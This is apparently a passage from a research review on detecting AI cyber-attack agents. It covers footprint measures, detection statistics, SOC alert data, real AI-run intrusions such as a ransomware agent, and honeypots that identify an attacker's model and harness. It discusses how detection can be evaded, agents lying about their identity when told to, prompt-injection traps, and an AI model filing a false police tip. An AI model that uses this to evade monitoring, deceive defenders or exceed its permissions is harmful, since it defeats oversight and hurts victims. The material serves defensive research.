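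On operational security alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.50 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 0.07. GPT-4.1 scored 0.88, but it was judging transcripts from its own model, which may have helped. Some errors came from poor searching, as when weaker judges checked a few of the tool calls and concluded that a forbidden account never appeared. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4 failed an agent for scanning too little, although the requirement was to avoid repeating scans. More precise requirements fixed some of these errors.

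Caldwell and colleagues also note that judging operational security requires knowing what a tool does to its environment, which isn't obvious from a transcript. This limits their human check too, because the experts read the same transcripts as the models. The F1 scores measure how well a model matches an expert reader, not whether either was right about the records on the target.

### What a paired study would need

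A defender and a transcript judge see very different evidence. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of identifying the models behind attacks, assumes the defender sees only the requests and commands that reach the target, not the agent's messages or tool calls. A transcript can show unnecessary actions and warnings the agent ignored, but not which sensors were on or what a helper script did without printing output.

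Two StealthBench runs illustrate how much a run's score can differ from a count of its traces. Both agents had to prove that a low-level account could change user records. Trinity created one disposable user and got a perfect score in 32 steps. GPT-5.6 Sol overwrote the administrator's role and deleted all five existing users, and it scored 0 in 16 steps. The scores are sensible, but Trinity took twice as many steps and could easily have left more traces.

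To find out how well transcripts predict footprints, researchers would have to collect both from the same runs. *Synthetic APTs* comes close, since it gathers the attacker's and defender's logs from each session, but a single language model reads both and writes one report, so the two kinds of evidence aren't assessed independently. To keep the assessments independent, a study would need judges who see only the transcript and analysts who see only the telemetry. The researchers would also have to choose the sensors, the baseline and the footprint measure before anyone looked at the results.

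The judges should predict something countable, such as which of two runs left more bits of rare activity. Both runs should come from the same task, because a judge could otherwise do well by recognising that some tasks are noisier. Five runs of each of 14 tasks give 10 pairs per task, or 140 in total, though pairs that share a run aren't independent. Guessing would get half of them right. The judges should also beat a simple rule that picks the transcript with more commands, or there is little reason to use them.

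Human experts should also make predictions for some of the pairs, which would show whether the models misread the transcripts or the transcripts lack the information. Repeating the comparison with sparse and detailed sensor configurations would show whether the judges' accuracy depends on the logging. StealthBench's tasks and harness are public, so researchers could add sensors to its targets. Dawson and Wood list a comparison with endpoint detection software as future work. But small web applications produce few host events, so the study would also need a network of real machines. It should include runs where the two kinds of evidence are likely to disagree, such as a one-line command that scans a whole subnet, or a long series of aggressive commands that all fail before reaching the target.

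## Testing whether a footprint measure predicts detection

Footprint counts would be most useful to defenders if a larger count meant a better chance of detecting the intruder. No published study appears to have tested this directly by counting the records AI agents add to a defended network and comparing the counts with detections. Dawson and Wood describe the failures in StealthBench as "exactly the signals that defensive monitoring should detect". This is plausible, but only language models judged their runs.

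### One conspicuous event against 2,000 routine ones

Suppose each event has some probability *p* of leading a defender to the intruder, independently of every other event. The intruder goes unnoticed only if every event does, so for *n* events

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

Suppose each event has an independent probability *p* of being detected. An agent that adds 2,000 routine events with *p* = 0.00001 has a 1 − 0.99999²⁰⁰⁰ chance of detection, or about 2%. An agent that adds a single event with *p* = 0.5, perhaps by disabling antivirus software, has a 50% chance. Measured by event count, the first agent's footprint is 2,000 times larger, but defenders are about 25 times as likely to detect the second agent. The first agent would need to add about 69,000 routine events to reach a 50% chance of detection.

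Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each event has the weight

*w* = −ln(1 − *p*).

A routine event in this example has a weight of 0.00001, and disabling the antivirus software has a weight of 0.69. Under this model the ideal footprint measure is the total weight, and a raw count is a good substitute only if all events weigh about the same. Weighting events by rarity means guessing their weights from the baseline, without any detection data. The guess can be badly wrong because a rare event that no alert rule covers has a true weight near zero.

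### Alerts that nobody acts on

An event usually leads to detection only if a rule fires and someone acts on the alert. If a rule always fires on an event but analysts open only one in 50 of its alerts, the probability *p* that the event leads to detection is 0.02.

Analysts skip alerts partly because so many are false. As in the Los Alamos login data, this is largely because attacks are rare. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *APTInvestBench*, built a test of AI investigators from 56 reconstructed attacks and generated background activity. Attack records make up less than 0.07% of its 16.4 million log records. Suppose a detector flags 99% of malicious records and only 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million records, of which 700 are malicious, it flags

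malicious: 700 × 0.99 = 693

harmless: 999,300 × 0.001 ≈ 999.

So only about 41% of the flagged records, or 693 ÷ (693 + 999), are malicious. If one record in 10,000 were malicious, the share would be 9%.

The best data on real alerts comes from the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a US research centre. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed the centre's network alerts from Zeek (formerly Bro). Of 14,429,534 alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, successful attacks caused 1,114, or about 0.01%. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and at least 49% were correct alerts about activity with an innocent explanation, such as a security test the centre had paid for. The researchers couldn't explain the remaining 24%, which may include missed attacks.

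Even the total of 1,114 true alerts overstates how common they usually were, because one intrusion caused 1,101 of them. The other two successful attacks in that period caused 13 between them, or about one in 1.1 million.

Yang and colleagues also matched alerts to 11 successful attacks from 2018 to 2022. The alert logs are intact for nine of them:

| What the intruder did | Related alerts | All alerts that day | How the SOC found out |
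|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into a database server, then scanned | 1,101 | 17,839 | Zeek |
| Used a stolen account to scan | 22 | 163,878 | Zeek |
| Exploited an unknown flaw, then scanned | 18 | 124,154 | Zeek |
| Used an open port to flood other systems | 12 | 17,946 | Zeek |
| Mined cryptocurrency from an internal account | 1 | 24,921 | Zeek |
| Leaked credentials from a stolen account | 2, both irrelevant | 55,499 | A user |
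| Leaked data from a stolen account | 0 | 82,959 | Another party or tool |
| Sent phishing emails from a stolen account | 0 | 134,847 | A user |
| Mined cryptocurrency from a stolen account | 0 | 31,438 | Another party or tool |

One relevant alert was enough in one case. In another, there were 1,101, and the analysts still took almost three and a half hours after the first to cut off the database server. But the table can't show how the number of alerts affects the chance of detection, because it contains only attacks that somebody eventually found.

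The two mining cases show how much *p* depends on the defence. The first, an intrusion, caused no alerts, and the SOC then wrote a rule for mining. When an internal user later mined, the rule fired once and the SOC caught it. A weight therefore applies to an event only under a particular set of rules, and changing the rules can move it from near zero to near one.

Staffing also affects detection. After automatic blocking, about 13,764 alerts a day remained for a team of nine. The SOC discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m., although more attacks began outside working hours. An event at 3 a.m. is probably less likely to prompt quick action than the same event at 9 a.m. The quality of the rules also affects how much attention each alert gets. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on designing low-noise detection rules, cites research that attributes a large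 amount of unnecessary work to unspecific rules.

### When volume does matter

The simple model understates the importance of volume when a rule counts events. In the database intrusion, the first alert came after the break-in, when the compromised server contacted 250 machines within five seconds. A fixed *p* per event can't describe a rule that fires at 250 contacts, because the first 249 trigger no alert and the 250th does. The sequential scan test also depends on a series of results.

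A high volume of activity can also disrupt a service. Repeated password guesses may lock employees out of their accounts, and heavy scanning may slow a server until its users complain. These complaints can lead to detection even if no alert rule fires.

Some defences combine signals that would be too weak on their own. Roelofs (2024) tested such a method in a company with more than 50,000 employees, and it found all 592 known attacks with only two false positives, though this presumably covers only attacks that appeared in the company's alerts. Yang and colleagues scored each machine by the rarity of the different alert types it triggered in a day, and the three attacks they could check all stood out. This kind of score depends more on the variety of an agent's activity than on its volume, since repeating the same alert adds nothing.

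In other situations, the model overstates the importance of volume because many events share the same fate. Suppose an agent adds 700 events with *p* = 0.001 each. If they are independent, the chance of detection is about 50%. Now suppose the sensor works on only half of all days, with *p* = 0.002 on those days and zero on the rest. The average *p* is still 0.001, but the chance of detection falls to

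0.5 × (1 − 0.998⁷⁰⁰) ≈ 38%.

Analysts can create the same dependence. The database intruder caused 1,069 alerts of one type, and an analyst who dismissed the first would probably have dismissed the others. Software can also merge events before anyone sees them. Zeek may summarise a scan of 200 machines in one alert, so the defender has one chance to notice it instead of 200.

### Designing the validation study

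Testing whether footprint measures predict detection requires many agent runs against a fixed defence. For each run, evaluators would record the footprint measures and whether the defenders detected the agent. They would fit the relationship on some defences and then test it on another with different rules and analysts.

They would first have to define detection strictly. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, measured false alerts on a network of 37 virtual machines with no attacker present. In each 30-second step, the chance of a false alert averaged 1.7% per type of attack activity, and 3.3% when simulated employees were at work. A two-hour run has 240 steps. If they were independent, an idle network would produce at least one false alert of a given type with probability

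1 − 0.983²⁴⁰ ≈ 98%.

Counting any alert as a detection would therefore mark almost every run as detected, including those with no intruder. A better definition requires the defender to name a host or account that the agent was using, based on something the agent did. Experimenters should also mix in idle runs, without telling the defenders which ones they are, to measure how often the defenders report an intruder who isn't there.

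Keeping the defence fixed is also difficult. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) reports automated attacks against Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial EDR product, on eight machines. The researchers work for Horizon3.ai, which sells the attack tool they used. In early trials, leftover alerts from previous runs raised the machines' risk ratings, and the product then isolated machines and blocked accounts during later runs. Several consecutive tests produced almost no attack data. The researchers now clear alerts and reset risk ratings after each experiment, but the product's autonomous behaviour still varied during the evaluation.

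In a footprint study, leftover alerts like these would make small footprints seem to cause detection, because the defence would detect later runs quickly and cut them short. Evaluators should reset the defence as well as the hosts between runs, and randomise the order of the agents. The fixed script that runs with each batch can also reveal drift in the defence. Nyberg and colleagues adopted a similar check after a fault left their attack tool doing very little for several rounds. They credited the defenders until they noticed that a defender that did nothing scored just as well. From then on, they started each day with an attack on the undefended network.

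Even a perfectly stable defence shortens the runs it detects if it is allowed to respond. The evaluators could let the defenders report intruders without stopping them, although an agent that faces no consequences may be less careful. Otherwise, they can divide each run into ten-minute windows, discard everything after the first detection, and fit

chance of detection in a window = 1 − exp(−Σ *w*ₖ*n*ₖ),

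where *n*ₖ is the number of events of type *k* in the window and *w*ₖ is the fitted weight of that type. This is the simple model again, with one weight per event type. If a failed login has a weight of 0.0002 and a new service 0.3, then a window with 500 failed logins and one new service has a total weight of 0.4 and a 33% chance of detection.

### Confounders and statistics

Run length is the most obvious confounder. A six-hour run gives defenders more time to notice the agent and usually produces more events than a one-hour run, so event count and detection will be related even if nobody looks at the events. Comparing windows of equal length partly solves this.

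An agent's success can distort the relationship between footprint and detection in either direction. A successful agent reaches more machines and leaves more traces, but an agent may also succeed because nobody noticed it. In StealthBench, the two models with the best stealth scores on solved tasks solved fewer than half of their runs. Comparing agents at the same milestone removes part of this distortion.

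The attack path affects detection because some routes cross more sensors than others. Nyberg and colleagues used two settings for their attacker, one that headed for the payroll server and one that explored more widely, and this choice affected the results more than anything else they varied. They also found that the machine where every attack started had no monitoring software, so its activity couldn't trigger host alerts. Evaluators should compare runs that took the same path, or at least include the path in the statistical model.

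The harness can affect the footprint too. StealthBench's harness stops any command after 30 seconds, while some of its targets require a 60-second pause after too many requests. An agent may therefore fail to wait long enough partly because its tools make waiting awkward.

A footprint measure is useful only if it improves on predictions from run length, progress and path alone. The evaluators should report at least these results, all from the defence that they left out of the fitting:

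- **Discrimination**, the ability to rank detected runs above undetected ones, measured by AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5.
- **Calibration**, the match between predicted and actual rates. If the measure gives 50 runs an 80% chance of detection, defenders should detect about 40 of them.
- **Intervals** around both.

A measure can rank every run correctly by its chance of detection and still be badly calibrated, for example if it predicts an 80% chance for runs that defenders detect 40% of the time. Such a measure would be good enough for choosing the less detectable of two agents, but not for telling a company how likely it is to notice one. A change in the defence is likely to affect calibration more than the ranking, since a less attentive team lowers every probability but may not change the order.

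The confidence interval for the AUC will be wide unless the study is large. With an AUC of 0.75 and ten detected and ten undetected runs, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 0.97. With 50 of each, it narrows to about 0.65 to 0.85. Both calculations assume independent runs, but repeated runs by one agent on one network resemble one another, so the real intervals would be wider. To estimate them, evaluators should resample whole agents or networks instead of single runs.

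### Evidence from defended ranges

*Synthetic APTs* has the closest published data. It describes 20 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 attacked an enterprise or military network while an AI defender tried to stop it. According to the results table, the defender noticed the attacker in 13 runs and missed it in four (the paper's text gives three misses). The other three runs had no usable detection time.

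The paper doesn't publish event counts, but it lists how many distinct techniques each attack used from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue. The median was 17 in the detected runs and 29 in the missed ones. As a predictor of detection, the technique count has an AUC of 0.22, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the attacks that defenders missed usually used more techniques than the ones they detected.

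An intruder that nobody stops gets further and has more opportunities to use new techniques, so these results don't show that using more techniques hides an attack. The networks also differed. Barriers between parts of the military network stopped most attacks early, and those attacks used few techniques. In the enterprise network alone, the medians are 25 and 29 and the AUC rises to 0.33. With only three missed runs there, even that figure is little more than an illustration of how confounding can affect the results.

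High volume didn't guarantee detection either. On the military network, one attacker made more than 80,000 password guesses, and the defender, a small model called alias2-mini, never detected it. On the enterprise network, alerts about password guessing led the same model to another attacker in about eight minutes. Opus 4.6, defending the military network, took about 90 minutes to detect an attacker that made more than 50,000 guesses. In most of the enterprise runs, the attackers also took over the defenders' own management software, whose commands looked like legitimate administration.

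Early detection didn't always help. The attacker that the defender noticed in eight minutes went on to compromise every host. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports a similar result: alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did but still lost 11 of 13 hosts, as many as with no defender. A validation study should record detection and containment separately, because a footprint measure might predict detection well without predicting how much damage the agent does.

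Nyberg and colleagues' study, from September 2026, is the largest of these experiments. Lore, an automated attack tool that isn't a language-model agent, attacked the network in 134 two-hour runs. Some of the defenders were policies trained on simulated attacks, one followed a fixed rule of responding to every alert it could, and five were people with experience in log analysis. All the defenders could shut down machines or cut them off from other parts of the network.

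The researchers measured cost, not detection, and the table shows the averages with simulated employees present. Damage is the cost of machines that Lore compromised, and disruption is the cost of machines that the defender disabled or cut off.

| Defender | Payroll attack: damage | Payroll attack: disruption | Exploring attack: damage | Exploring attack: disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 0 | 10,875 | 0 |
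| Fixed rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 2,050 | 10,107 |
| Learned policy | 1,435 | 11,770 | 1,815 | 12,456 |
| Learned policy, trained with false alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 3,032 | 5,565 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 1,806 | 1,069 |

The automated defenders limited damage mostly by reacting to a great many alerts, including false ones. The human defenders worked from alerts produced by the same monitoring system but caused far less disruption, and they limited damage from the exploring attack about as well as any automated defender. This supports the idea that *p* depends heavily on who reads the alerts, although only three people faced the payroll attack and two faced the exploring attack.

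The researchers published the alerts, Lore's activity log and the simulated employees' activity. Someone could use these data to count Lore's traces in each run and test whether the count predicts a defender's first correct response. The result would apply to an attack tool on a single network, so the test would serve only as a pilot for a study of AI agents.

### When agents try to minimise the measure

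A footprint measure may predict detection among agents that ignore it, but stop predicting detection once developers train or instruct agents to lower it. Event counts clearly carry this risk because they can correlate with detection without causing it. A careless agent tends to run many unnecessary commands and also to do things that trigger alerts. If it cuts only the unnecessary commands, its event count falls but the alerts remain.

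Suppose an agent adds 2,000 routine events, each with a 0.00001 probability of being detected, and one conspicuous event with a probability of 0.5. Its overall chance of detection is about 51%. After training to reduce its event count, it adds only 200 routine events but still adds the conspicuous one. Its event count has fallen by 90%, but its chance of detection is still about 50%.

The change can even make detection more likely. Suppose another agent adds only the 2,000 routine events and has a 2% chance of detection. It learns to replace half of them with one tool whose use has a 20% chance of leading to detection. Its event count falls by almost half, while its chance of detection rises to

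1 − 0.99 × 0.8 ≈ 21%.

Weights fitted to real detections are harder to exploit than a raw count, but they cover only the event types seen in the original runs. An agent under pressure may behave in ways that no earlier agent did, which would make the fitted weights guesses. The weights may also become outdated if the defence changes, as it did when the SOC added its mining rule.

Evaluators can test whether a footprint measure still predicts detection when an agent is told to keep its footprint small. They can run the same agent with and without that instruction, against defenders whose data they did not use to fit the measure. If the measure's AUC for predicting detection falls from 0.8 to 0.6 under the instruction, a lower footprint score is much weaker evidence that the agent is harder to notice. Evaluators should also keep some measures out of the agent's training and instructions, and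 repeat the validation for new agents. Training the agent directly against the defenders would avoid relying on a proxy, but it would also teach the agent to evade detection.

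## Traces that exposed AI intruders in real systems and honeypots

Published accounts of real intrusions show which traces have led defenders to an AI agent. They can't show how often such traces expose an agent, because most come from firms that sell detection products and can describe only the intrusions they found.

### Five cases from security firms

In November 2025 Sysdig, which sells cloud monitoring, observed an intrusion into an AWS environment. Brucato reports in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* that the attackers found credentials in publicly readable storage, then gained more privileges by changing the code of a Lambda function, a small program that AWS runs on request. They went on to use 19 AWS identities, run language models at the victim's expense and start machines with graphics processors. Sysdig concluded that the attackers had used language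 models to automate the work. It calls the attack "AI-assisted", so people may still have made the main decisions.

Sysdig's second case is better evidence about agents. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes a ransomware attack that Sysdig believes a language model ran from start to finish. The intruder entered through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and sent its commands as Python scripts. Sysdig captured more than 600 of them. Clark mentions text planted for the intruder to read, so the Langflow server was probably a honeypot, a decoy meant to attract and record intruders. If so, Sysdig didn't have to pick the attack out of normal business activity, as a company would.

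The captured scripts led Sysdig to the agent's real target, a separate production database server. They show the agent encrypting 1,342 configuration items, deleting the originals and leaving a ransom note. The agent printed the encryption key once and never saved it, so paying the ransom would not have recovered the data. Even with the scripts in hand, Sysdig couldn't establish several basic facts:

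- where the agent got the database's administrator password
- whether it copied any data before deleting it, as a comment in one script claims
- whether the Bitcoin address in the ransom note belonged to the attacker, since it is a live wallet but also a common example in Bitcoin documentation that a model could have memorised

Elastic's *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds*, from November 2026, uses CloudTrail records to follow a 16-day intrusion across eight identities in four AWS accounts. Elastic attributes the intrusion to CyberStrikeAI, an offensive framework (a ready-made harness with attack tools). The firm built two detection rules from the case, so the records were enough to recognise the activity afterwards, but that doesn't mean a rule caught it at the time.

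*Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), from the cloud security firm Wiz, describes a campaign that used ARTEX, an open-source framework with hundreds of modified copies. Wiz linked it, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November 2026. At one of them, the agent used stolen credentials to read private source code, then abused the software build system to reach the cloud account and copy out its secrets. Wiz's rules caught the activity without looking for AI. They flagged events that would be just as suspicious if a person had caused them, such as the creation of a container with full access to its host.

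Wiz later inferred that one operator was behind the separate attacks. The evidence included an unusual build of Amazon's programming library, overlapping proxy addresses, and a task number that kept rising from one victim to the next. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) also describes machine-speed intrusions with ARTEX, but the group works with Wiz, so its report isn't independent confirmation.

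*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to break into several kinds of platform. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, tracked the campaigns. The agents used standard tools but left distinct operational traces. A list of the programs that ran would therefore look much like a human intruder's, and any sign of an agent has to come from how the agent used those programs.

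### Tempo

Elastic's 56 calls came about 2.5 milliseconds apart. No language model chooses a next step that quickly, so a program must have sent them all after a single decision. The timing proves that the calls were automated, but an ordinary inventory script could produce the same burst. Elastic advises analysts using its rule that counts rapid cloud calls to check whether the identity belongs to documented automation and whether the calls match known inventory work.

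Agents can also be slow. In *Catching AI Red Teamers in the Wild*, Candela describes a suspected agent that sent a honeypot 58 requests in 19 minutes from one exit of the Tor anonymity network. Elastic's burst had almost the same number of requests, but the suspected agent took about 8,000 times as long. The security firm LimaCharlie describes agents as faster than people but slower than scripts, with irregular pauses while the model reasons. That description fits the gaps between an agent's decisions, but not the bursts of activity that one decision can start.

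A better sign is how quickly the intruder responds to something it couldn't have known in advance. JadePuffer, Sysdig's name for the ransomware operator, tried to create an administrator account on the target's configuration service:

| Time (UTC) | What the agent's scripts did |
|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | Created the account, probably with a blank password hash |
| 19:34:36 | Tried to log in and failed |
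| 19:34:48 | Tried default credentials, and generated a hash for a simpler password |
| 19:35:07 | Deleted the account and recreated it, computing the hash another way |
| 19:35:18 | Logged in |

The agent had the right fix 31 seconds after the login failed. Clark argues that a person would need much longer to read the error, find its cause and write the 15-line script. A prewritten script might include a fallback for a failed login, but the agent's script addressed the specific cause. Someone pasting errors into a chatbot might come close to this speed once, but could hardly sustain it across more than 600 scripts.

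The total duration is weaker evidence. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a case from the security firm Sygnia in which a lone attacker used AI to complete in 72 hours an attack that would normally take weeks. A well-prepared human team could also finish in three days, and Elastic's fast-moving intruder was active for 16 days.

### Breadth

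The ARTEX campaign tried stolen cloud keys, public sign-up pages, password resets and open storage across many organisations. Almost every request came from a different residential or business internet address, and one target received requests from more than 220 addresses. Few administrators would produce that pattern, but criminals who guess passwords with ordinary scripts could produce it too, because they also rent pools of addresses.

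This spread undermines any count that groups records by source address. Each address appears to have made only one or two requests, so its fan-out is tiny and it would rarely reach the four failures the sequential scan test requires. Evaluators can instead group requests by credential, session or client software.

The number of identities is also ambiguous. Elastic's intruder used eight and Sysdig's used 19, but cloud administrators and deployment tools also switch between roles in their normal work. A role performing a task for the first time is more informative than the total number of identities.

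The ARTEX agents made grouping easier by putting words such as "pentest" and "recon" in the names of accounts, containers and client programs, often with the task number. Human penetration testers also use such labels, sometimes so that the client can recognise them. The labels therefore suggest a testing tool, and only their match with ARTEX's naming scheme suggests an agent. The labels don't identify the attacker, because unrelated operators use the same framework.

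### Repeated failures

A large number of failures is weak evidence that an intruder is an AI agent. The ARTEX agents tried many passwords and repeatedly hit sign-up pages, but ordinary software can also fail often. For example, a forgotten backup job with an expired password can fail every minute for months.

The intruder's response to a failure is more informative. A simple script repeats the same request or moves to the next item on its list, whereas an agent often changes the request to suit the error. When JadePuffer requested one data format from a storage service and received another, its next script could read the format it had received. When a deletion from the database failed because other records depended on the data, the next script dealt with that dependency first.

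Skilled administrators also troubleshoot this way, so the pattern has to be combined with speed or an obviously hostile goal. Detecting it also requires logs that keep the content of requests. A count of failed logins would include JadePuffer's first attempt but not the repair.

### Explanatory comments

JadePuffer's scripts contained comments explaining why the agent had chosen each target, including one that ranked databases by their expected return. Clark considers these comments strong evidence of a language model, since people rarely annotate a command they will use once. Trent (2026), in *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts*, calls such comments an increasingly reliable sign that an autonomous agent ran the operation.

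Comments in a script can suggest that a model wrote it, but they don't show that an AI intruder ran it, because a person may have asked a chatbot for the script and run it by hand. Administrators and developers now routinely use chatbots this way, so a heavily commented script on a company server is often harmless. A comment about which customer database to destroy is suspicious because of its content, whether a person or a model wrote it.

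Comments can also be wrong. Only the agent's own comment supports the claim that JadePuffer backed up the data before deleting it, and Clark found no evidence of a backup. Investigators should treat comments as statements of intent and look for separate records of the action, such as a network flow with a matching byte count. Comments are also available only if a sensor kept the script's text, which a process-start event for a saved script normally doesn't include.

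### Prompt logs

The most revealing traces are the prompts, which normally stay on the attacker's machine. In August 2026 Cisco's threat research group, Talos, analysed a large collection of files containing these prompts. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor had saved the files on the computers where attackers ran the agents.

One set of prompts came from someone building a tool to flood websites with traffic. The attacker told the model that the tool was for testing home networks, but later prompts showed that the attacker controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Another set documented a bulk-mail operation and showed that the model had drafted a series of campaign emails, but not whether anyone had sent them.

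In a third case, Talos recovered the attacker's standing instructions to the model, a permissions file, and the resulting tools and output, but no conversation. The permissions file listed 121 kinds of command that the agent could run without asking. Talos inferred with medium confidence that the attacker was a French speaker, because the working notes were in French and the instructions mentioned French voice input.

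Any developer who uses these products leaves the same types of file, so investigators have to read the files to tell whether they came from an attack. Investigators usually get them only when the attacker makes a mistake. For example, ARTEX originally exposed its control console to the internet by default, and many operators never secured it. For one attack, Wiz obtained the operator's leaked logs and could compare them with the traces on the victim's side. Of all these cases, this one comes closest to having the action log that a test would record.

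Signs of AI use are becoming less useful for detecting intrusions because employees use agents too. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related security alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Of these alerts, 94.1% were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks.

### A false tip marked as spam

One case from July 2026 left almost none of these traces. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October, along with other unintended actions by its models on real websites, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

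The model didn't break in, since anyone can use a public tip form. The only trace on the police side may have been one ordinary form submission, with no scan or failed login to attract attention. The police had the record all along, but it looked like any other bad tip. Anthropic was running the model and presumably had the harness's logs, yet the delay was still two months. A footprint measure would correctly rate this action as nearly invisible, but it wouldn't account for the real harm a false murder tip can do.

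The case also shows the gap in the security firms' reports. The public knows about the incident because the company running the agent disclosed it, and detection products would have had little to find.

### Identifying the model

Investigators sometimes learn which model an attacker used. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) names DeepSeek and a second commercial model. *Say Shibboleth* recounts how Unit 42 identified DeepSeek and a harness called Hermes Agent in a July 2026 campaign, using session logs and configuration files that the attacker had accidentally exposed. Most victims have only their own records, and two research projects have tested whether those are enough to identify the model.

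Ediga and Chattopadhyay (2026) built Trace, a classifier that identifies an attacking agent's model family from its shell commands on a honeypot. It was right in 98% of sessions when choosing among seven models. *Say Shibboleth* points out that each family was represented by one model and that every session came from a single scenario resembling a hacking puzzle. Trace may therefore have partly learned how each model solves that puzzle, and its accuracy could be much lower on a different network.

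The Shibboleth researchers built decoy services that make an agent reveal more about itself. Each service holds something an intruder wants, such as deployment keys, and releases it only after the agent passes several checkpoints, called gates. Some gates require the agent to name its model as a routine part of connecting. Others require a piece of writing, such as a note justifying a change to the system. A classifier compares the frequencies of two- to five-character sequences in the writing with those in samples from known models.

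The researchers tested 15 models on seven kinds of attack task. These are the shares of runs in which they identified the right model, when the classifier had already seen the same tasks and harnesses:

| Evidence used | Tool server | Change-request desk | SSH server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Writing | 45% | 54% | Not collected |
| Both | 91% | 92% | Not applicable |

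On a task or harness the classifier hadn't seen, the combined method still scored 90% to 92%. The score from writing alone fell to 36% in the worst case, compared with about 7% for guessing. Most of the success therefore comes from agents stating their names when a service prompts for them.

In 32% of runs, the agent gave at least one false name, often that of a retired model. The researchers take the first name that has the right format and isn't on their list of common false answers. This rule was right in 89% of runs across the three services, compared with 76% for taking the first answer.

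Asking openly for the name is far less effective. Candela's honeypot uses prompt injection, which plants instructions in the text an agent reads. The Shibboleth researchers compared a standard injection with their own gate, using five models. The gate obtained the true name in 14 of 15 runs, and the injection failed in all 30 of its runs. Every agent recognised the injection, and in 12 of the 21 runs the researchers could assess, the agent then called the server a trap.

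These results apply to services designed to extract information from visitors. An ordinary file server doesn't prompt visitors to name their model or write a paragraph, so a guess based on a typical victim's logs would be much weaker.

### How much one checkpoint reveals

The researchers define a gate's discriminative power as the average difference between what any two attackers would enter there. An attacker here means a configuration, which is one combination of model and harness. For two configurations *a* and *b*, the difference is the total variation distance between their answers:

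TV(*a*, *b*) = ½ × Σ |*P*ₐ(*x*) − *P*ᵦ(*x*)|,

where *P*ₐ(*x*) and *P*ᵦ(*x*) are the probabilities that *a* and *b* enter the answer *x*, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The distance is 0 if both answer in exactly the same way and 1 if their answers never overlap. The discriminative power of gate *g* is then

δ(*g*) = average of TV(*a*, *b*) over all pairs of different configurations.

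Take a login page with invented numbers. Configuration A enters the username "admin" 70% of the time and "root" 30% of the time, while B enters each half the time. Their distance is

½ × (|0.7 − 0.5| + |0.3 − 0.5|) = 0.2.

If A and B are equally likely to be the attacker, the best possible guess after one login has a (1 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 60% chance of being right, only slightly better than the 50% chance of a random guess.

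If we add configuration C, which always enters "deploy", its distance from both A and B is 1, so the page's discriminative power is (0.2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.73. Even with this high score, the page can't reliably separate A from B, because the distance between them is only 0.2. A defender who mainly needs to distinguish two similar models should look at the distance for that pair.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real agents, so the researchers estimated the power indirectly. They ran attacks with the five models that were hardest to tell apart and had another model try to sort the unlabelled records. Afterwards, they also asked the attacking agents whether they had suspected a trap. Another agent used both results to revise the service.

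### Identifying the harness

The harness has little influence on what the model writes, but it does control how commands run. The Shibboleth researchers built a separate decoy service to exploit this. Its log leaks three credentials, and some harnesses hide part of a credential before the model can read it:

| Leaked credential | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
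| Password inside a web address | Visible | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Two-part token | Hidden | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Three-part token | Hidden | Hidden | Visible | Visible |

An agent that later presents the complete three-part token can't have received it through Hermes Agent or OpenClaw with their normal settings. That leaves OpenCode and Claude Code, so the service uses other probes to tell them apart. It delays one answer for 150 seconds and records when the harness gives up or lets the model do something else. It also checks whether several requests arrive at once or one after another. The researchers keep only the harnesses that fit every observation.

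The method identified the right harness in 92% of runs, ranging from 87% for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw to 96% for Claude Code. The researchers wrote the rules before the test runs, which makes the result more convincing. In 44% of runs, the evidence could only have come from the harness, and all of these identifications were correct. Most of the others relied on behaviour that the model could also have produced, such as sending requests one at a time. Some failures came from sessions with only four to six requests. Claude Code's score needs more caution because it ran with only one model, which no other harness used.

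### Agents told to hide their identity

The researchers then told six models never to reveal their names and to give a specified false one. The agents complied in 92% of runs. On the change-request desk, identification by declared name fell from 95% to 8%. The combined method also fell to 8%, because it accepts any declared name that looks valid.

The classifier could still identify the agents from their writing alone, and its score fell only from 81% to 77%. Both figures are higher than the 54% in the main test, but they cover six models instead of 15 and a single task that the classifier already knew. They therefore don't show how well it would recognise an agent that lies on an unfamiliar task.

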